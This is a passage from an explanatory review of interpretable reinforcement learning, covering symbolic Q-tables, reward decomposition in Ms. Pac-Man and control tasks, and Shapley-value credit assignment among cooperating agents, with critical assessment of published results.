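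A person who read the tables before the test could have spotted the missing penalty, which is an advantage over a DQN. But d'Avila Garcez and colleagues didn't print the learned tables. To explain the successful transfer, they looked at the two boards and called it "a reasonable assumption" that the agent had learned to move up and to the right. Neither they nor Garnelo and colleagues tested whether other people could understand their agents.

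### How fair the comparison was

The 2018 agent was given a list of objects, so unlike the 2016 agent, it couldn't make mistakes in recognising or tracking them. This may account for some of the gap between nearly 100% and 70%. The transfer scores for the two older agents also came from a different team's code, and no total points were available for either.

The DQN that d'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained performed poorly even on the fixed layout, and they say they hadn't tuned it extensively. Garnelo and colleagues' DQN is the fairer comparison on that layout, and it reached almost 100%. The 2018 agent scored over 90%, short of that result, but it was still making a random move 10% of the time, which kept its average below 100%.

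The rebuilt 2016 agent was a weak baseline too. It scored 15% on the transfer test, against 70% for the original. In many runs it collected nothing, which lowered its average. For example, an agent that scores 75% in one run out of five and collects nothing in the others averages 15%. Loops like the one with four pluses could explain the runs with nothing collected, especially since the agents made no random moves during the test that might have broken a loop. The original agent had some protection against loops because it ignored distant objects, but no such limit appears in the description of the rebuilt version.

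The learning rate may also have hurt the rebuilt agent. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues set it to 1, so every update replaced the old value. This works when each reward goes to the right object, but in the rebuilt agent a single misplaced reward could overwrite a correct value.

The DQN may have failed on random layouts partly because its training was short. Garnelo and colleagues stopped after 100,000 steps (1,000 rounds of 100) and thought that a DQN might eventually learn the random game if trained on it. Badreddine and Spranger (2019), in *Injecting Prior Knowledge for Transfer Learning into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms using Logic Tensor Networks*, trained a more advanced version of DQN for about 10 million steps on each variant of a similar game. The board was only 5 by 5, but the objects started in random places, and the network learned to play from the image alone.

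Their experiment also helps separate the effect of symbols from the effect of a transparent design. They gave the same kind of deep network extra maps showing where each type of object was, then changed the game's colours every 50 rounds of training. The network had to relearn the game after each change when it had only the image, but with the maps it learned faster and its score dropped less with each change. When the researchers instead changed which objects were good, the maps alone didn't help, but adding facts such as "go to circles" did.

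So an opaque network can also benefit from symbols supplied by hand. This doesn't show that Badreddine and Spranger's network would have matched the 2018 agent, because they didn't run that agent, and changing colours is a different test from moving objects. The missing comparison is with a deep network that receives the same list of objects as the 2018 agent and trains on the same fixed layout.

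### What the state of the art means here

Garnelo and colleagues had introduced the game only two years earlier, and the published scores to beat came from their prototype and the DQN they ran beside it. The 2018 agent has the best score among these agents on the transfer test, but this is a much smaller achievement than beating the StarCraft II scores.

DQN's fame from Atari games can make a win over it sound more impressive than it is. Resende Riquetti Dutra (2017), a co-author of the 2018 paper, calls DQN the state of the art in a master's thesis, *Neural network with deep symbolic reinforcement learning*. DQN was a strong general method, but nobody had shown it to be the best possible player of this game, and by 2018 researchers had published improved versions of it.

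A record score in this game would mean little anyway, because a programmer given the list of objects could write a short rule that walks to the nearest plus and goes around any minus, and it would probably score close to 100% without any learning. The 2018 result is still interesting because the agent learned to do this from rewards and then did it on layouts it had never seen. It is good evidence that the two changes fix real problems with adding up Q-values, but very little evidence that transparent agents can match the best opaque ones.

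No one seems to have independently replicated the 2018 results or built a version of the agent for a larger game. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues planned a version that would learn from images and tackle harder problems. Later researchers have combined symbols with deep networks that compute the Q-values. For example, *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) adds logical modules to an improved DQN to guide what it learns. People can inspect the symbols in such a system, but they can no longer look up each Q-value in a table.

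## Splitting the reward by type in Ms. Pac-Man and smaller tasks

The agent in the object-collecting game kept separate Q-tables for different types of object and added up their values. Reward decomposition does the same for named parts of the reward, like the robot's separate Q-values for the charger and the hole. In a video game, the parts might be points for food and penalties for touching a ghost. (Dividing one reward among several cooperating agents is a different problem.)

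In 2017, this approach set a record in Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game on which many research teams had already published scores. The agent also had a lot of knowledge supplied by hand, and its Q-values are harder to interpret than they look.

### How the parts add up

Suppose the reward is a sum of n parts:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

For any fixed policy, the Q-values then add up in the same way:

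Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The total future reward is a sum over moves, and each move's reward is a sum over parts, so adding up each part across all moves first gives the same total. The agent takes the action with the largest total.

This equation holds only if every part refers to the same policy. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, breaks that condition in its standard form. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, update each part toward this target:

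rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)

Here rₖ is the reward of type k, and the maximum is over the next actions for that part alone. Each Qₖ is therefore the value of pursuing one type of reward and ignoring the others. Adding these values can trap an agent, as it did in the example with four pluses.

Suppose an agent stands directly below a treasure worth 15 points, with a wall to its right. A gold bar worth 10 points is four moves away to the left. Reaching either one ends the episode, and γ = 0.99. HRA computes these values:

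| Move | Treasure | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the treasure | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 9.61 | 24.46 |
| Left, toward the gold | 14.70 | 9.70 | 24.40 |

The agent can't collect both, but the totals for "right" and "left" include both. It walks into the wall, stays in the same square with the same values, and repeats this until time runs out.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes an HRA agent in a grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. The agent stopped just below the treasure and kept walking into the wall. The separate Q-values showed that it did this because HRA predicted extra gold for every move that didn't end the episode.

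Their solution, called drQ, makes all the parts use the same next action. It first finds the action a⁺ with the largest total in the new state, then updates every part toward this target:

rₖ + γ Qₖ(s′, a⁺)

In the example, the best action from the starting square is up, so the gold value of walking into the wall falls to 0. The totals become 15 for up, 14.85 for right and 14.70 for left, and the agent takes the treasure.

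Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted this rule from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents. They proved that the version using tables converges to the best policy and the correct value of every part, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world their network version found the best policy and learned almost exactly the right Q-values, while HRA failed to learn the task.

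### How the Ms. Pac-Man agent works

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points. Fruit also earns points.

Van Seijen and colleagues knew that separate maximisation was unsound in general. Each part of their Ms. Pac-Man agent instead estimates what would happen if the player moved at random, so all the estimates refer to the same policy. The agent then picks the move with the best estimates. This is usually much better than a random move, because positions close to food also score well for a random walker. The researchers found that this method worked well in navigation tasks, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy.

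The agent creates a value function for each position it visits in the maze. The function gives every move a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when a random walker would tend to reach that position sooner after the move. To evaluate a move, the agent takes the move's score for each object's current position, multiplies it by a weight for that type of object, and adds the results.

The initial weights were 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost. Suppose moving left has a value of 0.5 for the position of a pellet and 0.02 for the position of a ghost. The weighted total is 10 × 0.5 − 1,000 × 0.02 = −15, so the agent would prefer a move with a total of 0.

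With the plain sum, the agent struggled to finish a level because the ghost penalties outweighed the last few pellets. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the point-scoring total to lie between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost weight to −10.

The agent therefore relied on a lot of task knowledge:

- It received the positions of 11 kinds of object as separate grids instead of a raw image, plus the direction Ms. Pac-Man was facing.
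- It had a separate reward for each object, with weights chosen by hand.
- It had a penalty for touching a ghost, which isn't part of the game's score.
- It learned to reach positions in the maze, with separate value functions for each of the four maps, instead of learning only from points.
- Its designers added random values during the first 50 steps of an episode and a bonus for moves it had rarely tried.

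### The record and what produced it

Researchers test Atari agents from two kinds of start. In the first, the agent waits for a random number of steps before it can act. Ms. Pac-Man begins with an inactive period longer than this wait, so every game still starts the same way, and van Seijen and colleagues call this a fixed start. In the second, called a random start, the agent takes over from a human player at some point in a game.

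| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agents | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C with object grids | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA clearly reached the state of the art of 2017. Other teams had set the two earlier records, one with an agent called STRAW and the other with a dueling network. HRA's score hardly fell with random starts, so it hadn't just learned one good opening.

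The A3C rows show that the object grids alone did not produce the gain. Van Seijen and colleagues trained A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for 800 million frames, compared with about 150 million for HRA. The object grids raised A3C's fixed-start score by 12% and slightly lowered its random-start score.

But this control agent had only one of the advantages listed for HRA. It didn't have separate value functions for positions in each maze, and van Seijen and colleagues mention the ghost penalty only for HRA. So we can't tell from the comparison how much of the record came from splitting the reward and how much from the other knowledge.

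The researchers ran a closer comparison on a smaller task, where an agent collects five fruits on a 10-by-10 grid. HRA and a DQN used the same network and inputs, and the only important difference was that HRA had a separate reward for each of the ten places where a fruit could appear. HRA learned much better. Removing irrelevant inputs from each part of the network improved HRA further but made the DQN worse. This is good evidence that splitting the reward can make learning easier, at least when each part of the reward depends on very little of the state.

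### The perfect score

The same paper reports that a different version of the agent scored 999,990, the highest score the game can display before the counter returns to zero. This version recorded every sequence of actions that completed a level without losing a life. When it reached the same level again, it gave those actions such high values that it always repeated them.

This worked because the emulator is deterministic. From the same start, the same actions always produce the same results, including the ghosts' movements. The agent needed its learned values to get through each level the first time, but after that it repeated the actions it had recorded. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the memory doesn't generalise and that this experiment exploits a weakness of the fixed-start test.

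Microsoft publicized the result less carefully. *Divide and conquer*, van Seijen's short announcement, attributes the maximum score to a "divide-and-conquer method" with broad implications for complex tasks. The scores of 25,304 and 23,770 are the ones to compare with other agents.

### Later scores

HRA's record lasted for about two years. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduces MuZero, an agent from DeepMind that learns to predict the game and uses its predictions to plan ahead. The paper also lists scores for two earlier deep agents, Ape-X and R2D2:

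| Agent | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Ape-X | 11,255 | 6,135 |
| R2D2 | 42,282 | – |
| MuZero | 243,401 | 230,650 |

MuZero scored nearly ten times as much as HRA on both tests, and it learned from the screen image without a list of objects.

The test conditions match well. Both papers use the same two kinds of start and give the same human score for random starts, 15,375. Their human scores for the fixed start differ (the MuZero paper gives 6,952), but this doesn't affect the comparison between agents. MuZero's games stopped after 30 minutes, which can only have lowered its scores.

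Other strong agents scored lower than MuZero's best run but still beat HRA. *Agent57* (2020) reports 63,994. Versions of MuZero in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) scored between 51,310 and 70,660, two of them in a harder test where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. The highest score in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) is 456,123, by the agent Go-Explore, but the table doesn't list its start conditions, so MuZero's result is a safer comparison.

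HRA looks better when we consider how much training each agent needed. *Learnable Behavior Control* lists 20 billion frames for MuZero, more than 100 times as many as HRA used. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduces MEME, an efficient agent that scored 22,853 after 200 million frames and 29,748 after a billion. If their start conditions were comparable, HRA roughly matched this much newer opaque agent when training was short. HRA's hand-supplied knowledge probably explains much of this result, because MEME had to learn the game without it.

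### Reading 1,800 value functions

HRA learned close to 1,800 value functions. Each one covers only Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction, and the agent stores it as an exact table. Together, the tables can hold about 14 million numbers (4 maps × 400 positions × 950 states × 9 actions).

Nobody could read all of that, but understanding one move doesn't require it. The move's total comes from the objects on the screen. A display could group them into pellets, fruit, ghosts and blue ghosts, and the four bars for each move would be easy to compare.

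The bars would be harder to interpret. A high value for a pellet doesn't mean that the agent expects to eat it soon, because the value is calculated for a player who moves at random. The agent also looks up each ghost's value at its current position, as if the ghost would stay there. The numbers accurately show how the agent chose its move but poorly predict what will happen next. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted faster learning and didn't test whether anyone could understand the agent.

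### Explaining why one action beats another

Erwig, Fern and colleagues suggested using reward types for explanation in their 2018 paper *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They asked programmers to label the types of reward in a program that learns some of its own decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues then defined two kinds of explanation that compare a pair of actions.

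A reward difference explanation subtracts the Q-values of one action from those of the other, one reward type at a time:

Δₖ = Qₖ(s, a₁) − Qₖ(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. Suppose a spacecraft is about to land, and the agent prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing. The differences might be:

| Reward type | Difference |
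|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +6 |
| Staying upright | +1 |
| Fuel | −3 |
| Distance from the landing pad | −2 |

The total is +2, so the agent fires the engine.

With a dozen reward types, such a list is hard to follow. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only enough reasons to account for the choice. Its positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 5. The crash reward alone contributes an advantage of 6, so MSX⁺ includes only that advantage and leaves out the small one for staying upright.

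The negative half, MSX⁻, contains the disadvantages that make every reason in MSX⁺ necessary. To find it, we remove the smallest reason from MSX⁺, add up the rest, and find the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs this sum. MSX⁺ has only one reason here, so the sum is zero and any single disadvantage outweighs it. The rule is to choose the largest, which is fuel. The short explanation is that the agent fires the engine to avoid a crash, even though this uses fuel.

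The explanation can't always be shortened. If the differences were +4, +3, −3 and −2, the disadvantages would still add up to 5, and MSX⁺ would need both advantages to exceed that. Both disadvantages would stay in the explanation too, because removing the +3 would leave an advantage of 4, which neither disadvantage outweighs alone.

Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty when every difference favours the chosen action. Their formula doesn't quite give this result, because it requires the advantages to add up to more than 0, and an empty set adds up to 0. A program can treat this as a special case and report that the action is better in every respect.

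They tried the explanations on the grid world and on Lunar Lander, a simple simulator in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The method exposed several problems:

- The lander's choices depended almost entirely on extra rewards that designers had added to guide learning, such as one for being near the landing pad. The rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly mattered.
- An HRA agent crashed on purpose, in effect, because doing nothing avoided the predicted costs of fuel, speed and tilting.
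- Some HRA values were large and positive for rewards that could only be negative. The researchers traced this to the training algorithm, which had amplified small early errors.

A single Q-value would have hidden all of these. But the researchers interpreted the explanations themselves, on two easy tasks, and compared decomposed agents only with one another. Their paper provides evidence that the method is useful for debugging, but little evidence about whether decomposed agents match the best opaque ones.

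### Tests with people

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test with 124 people who were not AI experts. They recruited the participants at Oregon State University and excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course.

The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it. One group received no explanation. Another saw reward bars, which show the Q-value of each action split into six reward types. A third group saw heat maps of the features that most affected each Q-value, and the fourth saw both.

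At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. People who saw both explanations did significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were combined, people who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the heat maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086). But people who saw only the bars didn't do significantly better than people who saw no explanation.

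The bars did help some people find a flaw: the agent predicted penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The cause was the learning algorithm, SARSA, which evaluates the policy used during training, including its random moves. Some of those moves had hit friendly units. The finished agent no longer made random moves, but its Q-values still included the penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues designed drQ partly to avoid this problem.

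Explanations didn't consistently help people predict what the agent would do, and no group improved over the session. On one decision where the agent's own health was important, everyone who had seen only the reward bars guessed wrong. On three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some people with both explanations seem to have had too much to take in, since that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

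This is moderate evidence that reward bars improve understanding, mostly when combined with something else. The game was much simpler than a commercial strategy game, and 78% of the participants had experience with the genre. Anderson and colleagues showed them full sets of bars, so we can't tell from the study whether minimal sufficient explanations would have reduced the overload.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared reward decomposition with short summaries of an agent's behaviour in important situations. People generally found decomposition more useful for working out which rewards an agent prioritised, though the summaries also helped when two agents had only slightly different priorities. Decomposition displays these priorities directly, and identifying them is easier than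 predicting an agent's next move. Saulières lists at least six works that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation.

### Decomposition in continuous control

The best test of whether decomposition itself lowers performance comes from robot-like control tasks. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) modified soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong standard algorithm, to learn a separate Q-value for each part of the reward. They compared this version with the original on eight simulated tasks, including walking and landing a spacecraft, using the settings that other researchers had chosen for the original.

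Splitting the reward required almost no extra task knowledge. The rewards in these tasks were already sums of several terms, and the researchers gave the agent each term separately.

Their simplest version did significantly worse than SAC, partly because of how it handled Q-value estimates. SAC trains two networks to estimate each Q-value and uses the lower estimate, because learned Q-values tend to be too high. The simplest version took the lower estimate separately for each reward type, which had a surprisingly large effect. If one network estimates 5 and 1 for two reward types and the other estimates 2 and 4, both totals are 6. Taking the lower number for each type gives 2 and 1, for a total of only 3. MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this by taking all the parts from whichever network had the lower total.

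They also changed how the network learns, because an update that improves one part can make another worse. The new method, CAGrad, favours updates that help the part with the least improvement. With both changes, the decomposed agent did slightly better than SAC overall, although its scores varied more. It did significantly better on a difficult walking task.

So a decomposed agent can match one trained with the same algorithm without decomposition, once its designers solve a few training problems. This is stronger evidence than HRA's record because the two agents had the same task knowledge. But the comparison was only with SAC, and the best published scores on these tasks would be a harder test. The agent is also only partly transparent, because the decomposition shows what the agent expects from its actions, but a separate neural network chooses them.

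MacGlashan and colleagues introduced a measure of how much each reward type influences an action. It compares the direction in which the full Q-value pushes the action with the direction it would push if one part were missing. Since the full Q-value is a sum, the difference is just the push from that part:

influence of part k = λ × ‖∇ₐ Qₖ(s, a)‖

Here ∇ₐ means the rate of change as the action changes, and λ is a constant step size. (This form assumes every part has a weight of 1.) A part can therefore have a large Q-value but almost no influence. For example, if the agent will receive 100 points whatever it does, those points don't affect its choice.

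This measure helped with a two-legged walker that had learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The researchers made the penalty very small at first and increased it gradually, and the agent learned to walk sooner.

In Lunar Lander, the separate Q-values revealed a missing input. The simulator gave its landing reward only after the spacecraft had been still for many steps, but the agent couldn't tell how long the craft had been still. Adding a timer to the agent's inputs made its predictions more accurate.

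Several of the same researchers had worked on GT Sophy, a deep reinforcement learning agent that beat champion drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo. But their decomposition experiments don't include racing, so they don't show that a decomposed agent could drive as well as GT Sophy. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) covers an earlier step, using language models to write and test possible reward functions.

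### Newer uses

Much of the recent work uses decomposition to speed up learning. *SLAC* (2025) trains robots in the real world, where every attempt takes time. It learns a separate Q-value for each reward term and links that Q-value only to the actions that can affect the reward. This prevents the network from falsely connecting, for example, an arm movement with a reward that depends only on the wheels. The separate Q-values may also help people understand the robot, but their main purpose is to reduce the amount of practice it needs.

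To make decomposition easier to apply, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to read the code for a reward function, split the function into parts and name them. This removes some manual work, but the language model can make mistakes. A programmer can check that the parts add up to the original reward, although this wouldn't reveal a misleading name.

*Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still presents drQ and its two kinds of explanation among the main options, seven years after Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced them.

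*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) also splits the reward, valuing players' actions by shots, the end of a possession, and time with the ball in the attacking third of the pitch. The researchers chose the weights of these three parts by judgement, but an analyst can change them and immediately see new values for the same actions.

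However, those values still describe the old policy. If the analyst doubles the weight on shots, the new values show how much the expected shots would count under that weight, but not how players would behave if they had trained to value shots more. Finding that out would require learning the policy again. MacGlashan and colleagues give the same warning about their control agents.

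## Sharing credit by Shapley value among cooperating agents

The 2020 survey cites a third work, which splits a reward among several agents that earned it together, whereas reward decomposition splits one agent's reward by type.

Suppose three predators chase a prey, and the team earns 10 points for a capture. The simplest way to train them is to give each predator the full 10 points. But a predator that wandered off then gets the same reward as the one that caught the prey, so it may learn to wander off. Enough training often corrects this, but learning can be slow, and one predator may end up doing all the work.

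### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If agents join the group one at a time, each agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which earnings rise when it joins. This amount depends on who joined earlier, so the rule credits each agent with its average marginal contribution over every possible joining order.

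Suppose agent 1 would earn v(1) = 4 alone, agent 2 would earn v(2) = 2 alone, and together they would earn v(1,2) = 10.

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 first | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Agent 2 first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The shares are 6 and 4. For a team of n agents, the share of agent i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

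The sum runs over every group C, called a coalition, that doesn't include agent i, and |C| is the number of agents in it. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of C join before agent i.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the only method of sharing credit that has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that adds nothing gets nothing. If a game is the sum of two others, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

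A simpler rule would credit each agent with what the team would lose without it. In the example, agent 1 would get 10 − 2 = 8 and agent 2 would get 10 − 4 = 6. These credits add up to 14, which is more than the 10 the team earned.

The drawback of Shapley's rule is the amount of calculation it requires. Each agent can join 4 different coalitions in a team of three, but 524,288 in a team of 20.

### How SQDDPG learns the shares

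*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) built the rule into a learning algorithm called SQDDPG (Shapley Q-value deep deterministic policy gradient). The algorithm replaces v(C) with a Q-value for the coalition, which depends on the state and the actions of the coalition's members. An agent's share is then the average amount its action adds to a coalition's Q-value.

An agent's marginal contribution is the difference between a coalition's Q-value with the agent and its Q-value without the agent. Wang and colleagues considered learning both values difficult and unstable, so they gave each agent a neural network that predicts the difference directly. The network receives the state, the agent's action and the actions of the coalition's members, with zeros in place of all other agents' actions.

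To avoid going through every coalition, the algorithm puts the agents in a random order and uses the agents ahead of agent i as the coalition. It can repeat this several times and average the predictions. In two of the three tasks, Wang and colleagues used a single random coalition each time.

The game provides only the team's reward, r, so nobody can tell the networks what each share should be. Training instead makes the shares add up to the right total. It reduces the squared difference between Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), the sum of the current shares, and this target:

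r + γ Σ Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)

Each agent also has a second network, its policy. Training adjusts the policy toward actions that increase the agent's own share. Once training ends, the agents act using only their policies.

A weakness of this method is that the target constrains only the total. In the two-agent example, shares of 9 and 1 fit it as well as shares of 6 and 4. The agents also always play as a full team, so the training data don't include what a smaller coalition would earn.

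Wang's (2024) doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges the related problem that the predicted contributions may not fit any single set of coalition values. Suppose the network predicts that agent 1 adds 7 instead of 8 when it joins second, and gets the other three numbers right. The predicted contributions then add up to 9 if agent 1 joins second, but 10 if it joins first. Wang concludes that the shares may no longer be fair or add up to the team's best possible value.

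### The convexity assumption

The theory behind SQDDPG assumes a convex game, in which an agent adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Shapley shares are then stable, meaning no coalition could earn more by leaving the team. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that if each agent maximises its own share, the agents also maximise the team's total.

Many ordinary tasks aren't convex. Suppose any two of three predators can catch a prey worth 10 points, but one alone can't. The second predator to join adds 10 points and the third adds none. Each gets a Shapley share of 3.33, so any two of them get 6.67 together, although they could earn 10 without the third.

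This example also shows a gap in the paper's theory. Wang and colleagues' stated condition requires only that separate coalitions earn at least as much together as apart. The three predators meet this condition, but their shares still aren't stable.

Wang and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee convexity in applications. The remark follows a point about training getting stuck at a local maximum, so it may refer to how the team's value changes with the policies rather than to the separate condition on coalitions. In either case, the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find the best team policy.

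### Results on three small tasks

Wang and colleagues compared SQDDPG with four other deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Independent DDPG and independent A2C train each agent separately. MADDPG gives every agent a network that estimates the whole team's value, and COMA compares an agent's action with the other actions it could have taken. MADDPG is the closest to a control, since it uses the same basic learning method as SQDDPG but doesn't divide credit among the agents. None of the algorithms received special task knowledge.

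In Cooperative Navigation, three agents must cover three targets without colliding, and none is assigned a target. SQDDPG learned fastest, especially when it sampled more coalitions. However, Wang and colleagues expected every baseline except independent A2C to reach a similar score with more training, so SQDDPG's final policies may be no better than theirs.

In Prey-and-Predator, three predators chase a prey that moves at random. SQDDPG again learned fastest and eventually needed about 25 turns to catch the prey. MADDPG and independent DDPG came next.

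The clearest numbers are from Traffic Junction, where cars follow fixed routes through one or more junctions and can only accelerate or brake. Each car sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. The easy version has up to 5 cars, the medium one up to 10, and the hard one up to 20 cars and four junctions. An episode succeeds if no cars collide.

| Algorithm | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQDDPG | 93.26% | 88.98% | 87.04% |
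| MADDPG | 93.72% | 87.92% | 84.21% |
| COMA | 93.01% | 82.48% | 85.33% |
| Independent DDPG | 93.08% | 84.16% | 64.99% |
| Independent A2C | 65.01% | 67.51% | 60.89% |

SQDDPG's success rate is 0.46 percentage points below the best baseline's on the easy version, 1.06 above it on the medium one and 1.71 above it on the hard one. Wang and colleagues tested each trained algorithm for 1,000 episodes and report no uncertainty for the success rates. If the episodes were independent, the differences on the medium and hard versions would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance in the episodes alone. Variation between training runs would add to this.

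SQDDPG roughly matched the best baselines that Wang and colleagues ran, but that doesn't show that it matched the state of the art. Other teams had tested Traffic Junction with cars that could send each other messages, but this comparison didn't allow communication. It also left out VDN and QMIX, two well-known 2018 algorithms for cooperating agents.

### What the credits reveal

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a predator closer to the prey contributes more, so it should get more credit. They measured the correlation between each predator's credit and 1 divided by its distance to the prey. For SQDDPG the correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for COMA, 0.05 for independent A2C and about 0.01 for the other two methods.

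The p-value was tiny, so the link between closeness and credit is unlikely to be due to chance. But the link is weak, because a correlation of 0.32 means closeness accounts for only about 10% of the variation in credit. Closeness is also an imperfect measure of contribution, since a distant predator may be blocking the prey's escape. A better test would compare the learned credits with real Shapley values. Three predators can form only seven teams, so researchers could train each team and measure its reward.

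Even perfect credits could show only that predator 2's move was worth more to the team than predator 3's, not why predator 2 moved left. The policy that chose the move is still a neural network, though a small one with a single hidden layer. The agents don't use the credits when they act, so this is a weaker kind of transparency than in the Ms. Pac-Man agent, which chooses each move by adding up its separate values.

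### SHAQ and stronger baselines

The same four researchers later developed *SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021), an algorithm that uses the credits to make decisions. Each agent has its own Q-values, which also serve as its credits, and takes the action with the largest Q-value. A neural network still computes these values from what the agent has observed.

SHAQ builds on VDN, which assumes that the team's Q-value is the plain sum of the agents' Q-values. SHAQ changes this to a weighted sum:

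Σ δᵢ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

The weight δᵢ is 1 if agent i takes the action it considers best. For any other action, the algorithm learns the weight from sampled coalitions. On one StarCraft map, this learned weight settled at about 1.10, so the sum stayed close to VDN's. Even so, versions with the weight fixed near 1.10 did worse than the one that learned it.

Wang and colleagues tested SHAQ on 11 maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Each unit in this benchmark is a separate agent with a limited view, whereas a single agent controlled all the units in the DeepMind mini-games. The baselines included VDN, QMIX and two newer algorithms, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX. They trained each algorithm five times, and the graphs show the median and the middle half of the results.

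SHAQ had the best results on five of the six maps in the main comparison. A version of Weighted QMIX beat it on the sixth, where six units fight eight. Wang and colleagues describe SHAQ's performance on the other five maps as generally good, but in the abstract they claim superior performance "on all tasks".

Wang and colleagues also used a harder predator game, in which two predators must cooperate to catch a prey and a failed attempt by one alone is penalized. SHAQ solved every version. Weighted QMIX did worse than its designers had reported, apparently because Wang and colleagues made all the agents explore randomly for much longer. The ranking in this game therefore depends partly on the training settings.

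This is much better evidence than the Traffic Junction results, since the baselines were strong and the tasks were an established test. It shows that an algorithm with partly readable credits could match or beat the leading opaque algorithms of its time. But it doesn't support SQDDPG, the algorithm that the 2020 survey cites. Wang and colleagues ran SQDDPG on three StarCraft maps, and it learned only the simplest, which has three marines on each side. They think the main reason is that SQDDPG treats each order in which agents can join as a separate case, and there are 40,320 such orders for eight agents.

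SHAQ's credits are useful for spotting mistakes. In one position of the predator game, two predators catching a prey received 4.29 and 4.06. In another, two predators that stood beside a prey without trying to catch it received 3.29 and 3.12, and two far away received 2.84 and 2.47. In StarCraft, a marine that faced away from the enemy and was out of range received only 0.84.

The credits are much less informative when a team plays well. According to the theory behind SHAQ, all agents receive the same credit when they all act optimally, whatever their roles. In the two-agent example, the agents would get 5 each instead of 6 and 4. The equal split comes from an extra condition that Wang and colleagues add to link each share to the team's value. A person can therefore use the credits to find an agent that is playing badly, but not to find the most valuable member of a good team. Wang and colleagues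 chose and interpreted these examples themselves, and they didn't test whether other people could use the credits.

### Controlling voltage in a power network

Wang's thesis applies SQDDPG to a more practical problem, controlling the voltage in a local power network. Solar panels can push the voltage too high, and their inverters can correct this by supplying or absorbing reactive power, a form of power that does no useful work but affects voltage. Each inverter is an agent, and together the agents must keep the voltage within 5% of its target while wasting little power.

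Wang simulated networks with 33, 141 and 322 connection points and 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively, using electricity data from Portugal and solar data from Belgium. The thesis also introduces SMFPPO, which learns the coalition values and subtracts them to get consistent contributions. Wang judges that both algorithms generally performed well, but that two opaque ones, MADDPG and its relative MATD3, did too.

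Conventional control methods were harder to beat. In droop control, each inverter responds to its local voltage. On the summer and winter days Wang examined, droop control and both Shapley algorithms kept voltages in the two smaller networks within the safe range, and the Shapley algorithms generally wasted less power. On the largest network in summer, only droop control kept every voltage safe. Wang attributes droop control's success partly to a fast control loop inside each inverter, which the learned agents didn't have.

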